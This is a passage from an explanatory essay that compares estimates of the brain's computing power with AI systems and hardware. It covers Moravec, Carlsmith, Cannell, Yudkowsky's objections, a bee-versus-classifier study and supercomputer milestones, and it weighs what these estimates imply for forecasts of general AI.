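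The choice of classifier matters even more. ResNet-152, a network Microsoft published in 2015, uses only about 10¹⁰ FLOP per image. It is less accurate than CoAtNet-7, but networks of its generation were already more accurate than people on ImageNet.

| Program | Compared with | Scaled by | Estimate for the brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoAtNet-7 | V1 | neurons | 8 × 10¹⁵ |
| CoAtNet-7 | V1 | volume | 2.6 × 10¹⁵ |
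| CoAtNet-7 | all visual areas | neurons | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| ResNet-152 | V1 | neurons | 3 × 10¹³ |
| ResNet-152 | all visual areas | neurons | 2 × 10¹² |

The highest estimate is more than 4,000 times the lowest, although every row assumes ten images per second and a program that names objects about as well as people do.

### Carlsmith's estimates

The most thorough study of the subject is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote for the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, after consulting more than 30 experts. He calls the approach of Moravec and the LessWrong post the "functional method" and applies it to both the retina and the visual cortex.

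Carlsmith assumed that between 0.3% and 10% of the visual cortex does the kind of work an image classifier does, and he allowed for the ways classifiers are still worse than people. For example, ResNet-152 needs 10¹¹ FLOP/s to process ten images per second. If that covers 10% of the visual cortex's work, all of it takes 10¹² FLOP/s, or 3.3 × 10¹³ if it covers only 0.3%. Scaling up by the number of neurons gives about 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the whole brain. The range is this wide because nobody knows how much of the visual cortex's work is classification.

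It is hard to decide what counts as doing the retina's job. Moravec's 100 instructions detect an edge or a movement. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict how individual cells in the retina respond, and some of these networks need far more computing power. Carlsmith notes that they suggest higher totals for the brain, but he gives them even less weight than the estimates from the visual cortex.

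He trusted the functional method less than one based on counting the brain's parts. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each receives a signal every one to ten seconds. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP per signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He took the results from the visual cortex as weak evidence that this range isn't much too low. Overall, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that matching it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

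Counting parts has its own weakness, which Carlsmith illustrates with a computer chip. Nvidia's V100 has about 20 billion transistors and runs at about a billion cycles per second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might assume one FLOP per transistor per cycle and arrive at 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, but the chip performs about 10¹⁴. The estimate is 200,000 times too high because each useful operation takes many transistors. Neurons may work together in a similar way, as Moravec suspected. If so, it makes sense to start from what the tissue achieves, as the functional method does, even though we can't yet measure that well enough for the cortex.

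Estimates have not converged since then. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10¹⁵. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ and cites a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ in the literature. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) arrives at 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.7 × 10¹⁸, largely because it assumes that every neuron can fire 1,000 to 2,000 times per second, while real neurons average about one signal per second or fewer.

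### Bees and image classifiers

A bee's whole brain is small enough to compare with a program, without scaling up from one region. In 2004, Zhang and colleagues trained honeybees in a maze to fly to whichever of four pictures matched a sample they had just seen. The researchers then replaced the matching picture with another from the same category, such as a different landscape. The bees chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, although no one had trained them to sort pictures into categories.

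In 2021 an intern at Open Philanthropy compared the bees with a program that learns to recognise a new category of small images from a single example. The program was right 72.8% of the time with five options. The bees were right 60% of the time with four options, which corresponds to about 55% with five.

The program used about 2 × 10⁷ FLOP per image. A bee has about a million neurons and a billion synapses, and Carlsmith's way of counting gives the part of its brain that handles vision and learning about 4 × 10⁹ FLOP/s. If a bee takes five seconds to choose, it uses

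4 × 10⁹ × 5 = 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP,

or 1,000 times as much as the program. If general AI also needed 1,000 times less computing than the brain, it would arrive much sooner. The intern tried this in a forecast that Ajeya Cotra had built on Carlsmith's figures in 2020. The median date for AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did moved from about 2050 to 2035, but the intern recommended moving it only to 2045.

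Even that may be too much, because the five seconds is a guess. If the bee chooses a picture in a tenth of a second and spends the rest of the time flying, the factor of 1,000 falls to 20. The program also only classifies images, while the bee uses the same brain to judge distances, avoid walls and find its way out of the maze. Bees also learn new tasks from fewer examples than most programs need. The comparison is good evidence that bees and programs don't differ by a factor of a million on this task, but it can't show which is more efficient overall.

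### Cannell's forecast

Jacob Cannell, who wrote *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, made a bolder forecast in 2022. He proposed that the ability of a well-designed brain or network depends mainly on how much computing goes into its learning:

P = C × T,

where C is operations per second and T is the time spent learning. For an animal, T is the time it takes to grow up.

| System | Total operations while learning |
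|---|---|
| AlexNet | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| CLIP (a large version) | 10²¹ |
| Owl monkey's visual cortex | 10²¹ |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ |
| Human language areas | 10²⁴ |
| Human brain, to age 30 | 10²⁵ |

Cannell's strongest example is vision. Training CLIP, OpenAI's image recogniser, took about as many operations as an owl monkey's visual cortex performs while the monkey grows up, and he judged CLIP more capable than the monkey's visual cortex but less capable than a human's. Because the training of language models was also approaching the number of operations for the brain's language areas, he expected machines to match the whole brain once training runs reached 10²⁵ operations. He put that between 2026 and 2032, and gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2032. He thought new methods would be needed as well as bigger computers, but expected researchers to find them quickly once they had enough computing power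 to try them.

The close match between CLIP and the monkey is less impressive than it looks, because the monkey's total is an estimate. Cannell calculated it from the human total, assuming that an owl monkey has 1% of a human brain's capacity, grows up ten times faster and uses a tenth of its brain for vision. The human total depends on a rough conversion of one synaptic operation to about 100 network operations. Without this conversion, the monkey's visual cortex would have used 10¹⁹ operations, and CLIP would have needed 100 times as many to match it.

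His ranking also rests mostly on classification, or naming things in pictures, which he thought uses about 10% of the neurons for vision. He expected the other visual abilities to follow. Two years later GPT-4V, a much more capable system than CLIP, still did far worse than people on the classic vision problems in BLINK. The best systems of 2026 have closed much of that kind of gap, so Cannell was right that the other abilities would improve, but in 2022 machines had matched people only at classification.

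### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky rejects all such forecasts, whether they start from the retina, the whole brain or the history of evolution. He argues, in an imaginary conversation with Moravec and others, that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind takes at each level of knowledge. In his view, Moravec had a good graph of available computing power but knew almost nothing about the other two.

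Yudkowsky is confident that a mind could run on fewer operations than the brain uses. Most neurons fire at most about 200 times per second, so the brain has to do a huge number of things at once, while a chip can do a billion steps one after another each second. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse isn't always true. Neurons are also noisy, so the brain needs many of them to do what a few transistors do exactly. But if its builders don't know much about minds, the first AI could use computing power less efficiently than the brain does.

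Yudkowsky's best-known argument is an analogy with electricity. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy too differently for the comparison to mean anything. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that people take the comparison of computing power seriously only because they know less about it.

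A defender can reply that the number of operations is more closely tied to the task than power consumption is. To recognise a dog, both a neural network and the visual cortex have to combine information from many parts of the picture, however much power they use. The LessWrong estimate accepts that the comparison works only if the program's method is close enough to the brain's. Networks do share some features with the visual cortex, but the evidence that they use the same method is weak, so this reply helps Moravec only a little.

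Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec also replies that large errors make little difference when computers improve so fast. If computing power doubles every year, an estimate that is 1,000 times too low puts the date only ten years too early, because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. This works for moderate errors, but Carlsmith's range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ already covers 13 doublings, and going up to 10²¹ adds another 13. A forecast that can shift by about 26 years isn't much use for deciding whether general AI is near.

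The imaginary Moravec also argues that evolution produced human intelligence by blind trial and error, so engineers with as much computing power as a brain should be able to produce it too. Yudkowsky answers that supercomputers should then already have matched the eyesight and agility of spiders, whose brains are tiny. This is a good answer to anyone who expects an ability to appear as soon as the hardware is powerful enough. It is less effective against Carlsmith, who says the computing power he estimates would probably be enough with the right software, but warns that such software may be very hard to create. An estimate of that kind can show that general AI isn't being held back by hardware, but not how long the software will take to develop.

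### When the hardware arrived

The largest computers passed most of these estimates long ago. The dates below are based on a standard supercomputer speed test that measures FLOP/s, so the comparison with Moravec's estimate, which counts instructions, is approximate.

| Estimate for the brain (per second) | First supercomputer to reach it | What AI could do by then |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (Moravec, 1988) | Earth Simulator, 2002 | find faces in photographs |
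| 10¹⁴ (Moravec, 1998) | Blue Gene/L, 2005 | drive a car along a desert course |
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith) | Roadrunner, 2008 | translate web pages roughly |
| 8 × 10¹⁵ (CoAtNet-7 and V1) | K computer, 2011 | win the quiz show *Jeopardy!* |

(Yudkowsky dates the first of these thresholds to 2008, but by then the fastest machine was about 100 times beyond it.)

None of these systems came close to general AI, and in 2011 programs still couldn't reliably name the objects in ordinary photographs. Moravec's forecast of human-level machines by about 2010 was wrong, although supercomputers had reached his estimate of the necessary computing power early.

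Moravec pointed out in 1998 that nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of people are available. He expected AI to arrive only once the computing power became affordable. By 2020 a V100 chip offered about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for roughly $10,000, and within a few years graphics cards for home computers were about as fast at low precision. He was therefore right that the hardware would be cheap in the 2020s. Chatbots that could discuss almost any subject appeared in the same decade, so his forecast was more accurate than most from the 1990s.

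The agreement may still be partly luck, because Moravec's 10¹⁴ is the power needed to *run* a mind, and modern AI also has to learn. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and needs about two operations per weight for each token. At ten tokens per second, it runs on 3.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s, well below his figure. But training took 3 × 10²³ operations. A computer with 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would have needed

3 × 10²³ / 10¹⁴ = 3 × 10⁹ seconds,

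or about 95 years. Moravec had partly foreseen this. He suggested that factories might train robots on machines 1,000 times as powerful as the ones inside them. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, GPT-3's training would take about 35 days.

Cannell's threshold includes training, so it avoids this problem. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023. That exceeds Cannell's figure for a human brain, yet GPT-4 scored only 27 out of 100 under the definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues. A system can therefore use as much computing as Cannell attributes to a human upbringing without acquiring a person's range of abilities. This doesn't refute Cannell, because he expected the chance of success to rise gradually as more laboratories passed the threshold, and his deadline is 2032. The two Metaculus forecasts of July 2026, for 2028 and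 2032, are not far from his dates.

### Having the power and knowing what to run

The economist Robin Hanson raised this difficulty in the same commentary as Sandberg. Moravec had supported his case with the history of AI. Programs improved little between 1960 and 1990, while researchers had computers of about 1 MIPS, then improved quickly once researchers got faster ones. Hanson noticed that Moravec's examples, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that required so much computing that other researchers had avoided them. Those researchers worked on problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge, and there was no reason to expect progress on those problems to follow the speed of computers.

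Moravec replied to Hanson that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both a lot of computing and a lot of knowledge, but that under the conditions of the time computing power was "the pacing factor for AI". In his simple model, 1,000 researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer, AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year. The computers have to become a million times faster, which takes 20 doublings, so AI arrives in year 20. If the funder dismisses seven eighths of the researchers and spends the money on computers, each remaining researcher has eight times the computing power. That saves three doublings, so the hardware is ready in year 17. With only ten researchers left, it is ready in about year 14.

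Moravec didn't recommend this, because he doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries in 14 years. Hanson replied that the model was incomplete because it didn't specify how many experiments the discoveries would take or how many each researcher could run. That number is much the same as the one Yudkowsky says nobody has.

AlexNet, the network that transformed machine vision in 2012, shows how both computing power and knowledge can hold up progress. By Cannell's estimate, its training took 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. The Earth Simulator, which Japanese scientists used for climate research, ran at about 3.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, so at full speed it could have done the job in

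5 × 10¹⁷ / (3.6 × 10¹³) ≈ 14,000 seconds,

or about four hours, ten years before anyone did it. In 2002 there was no ImageNet to train on, and few researchers believed that a large neural network was worth the expense. Krizhevsky and his colleagues trained AlexNet in about a week on two graphics cards made for video games. Because the cards were cheap, they could afford to try designs that might fail, which is how researchers found out much of what to run.
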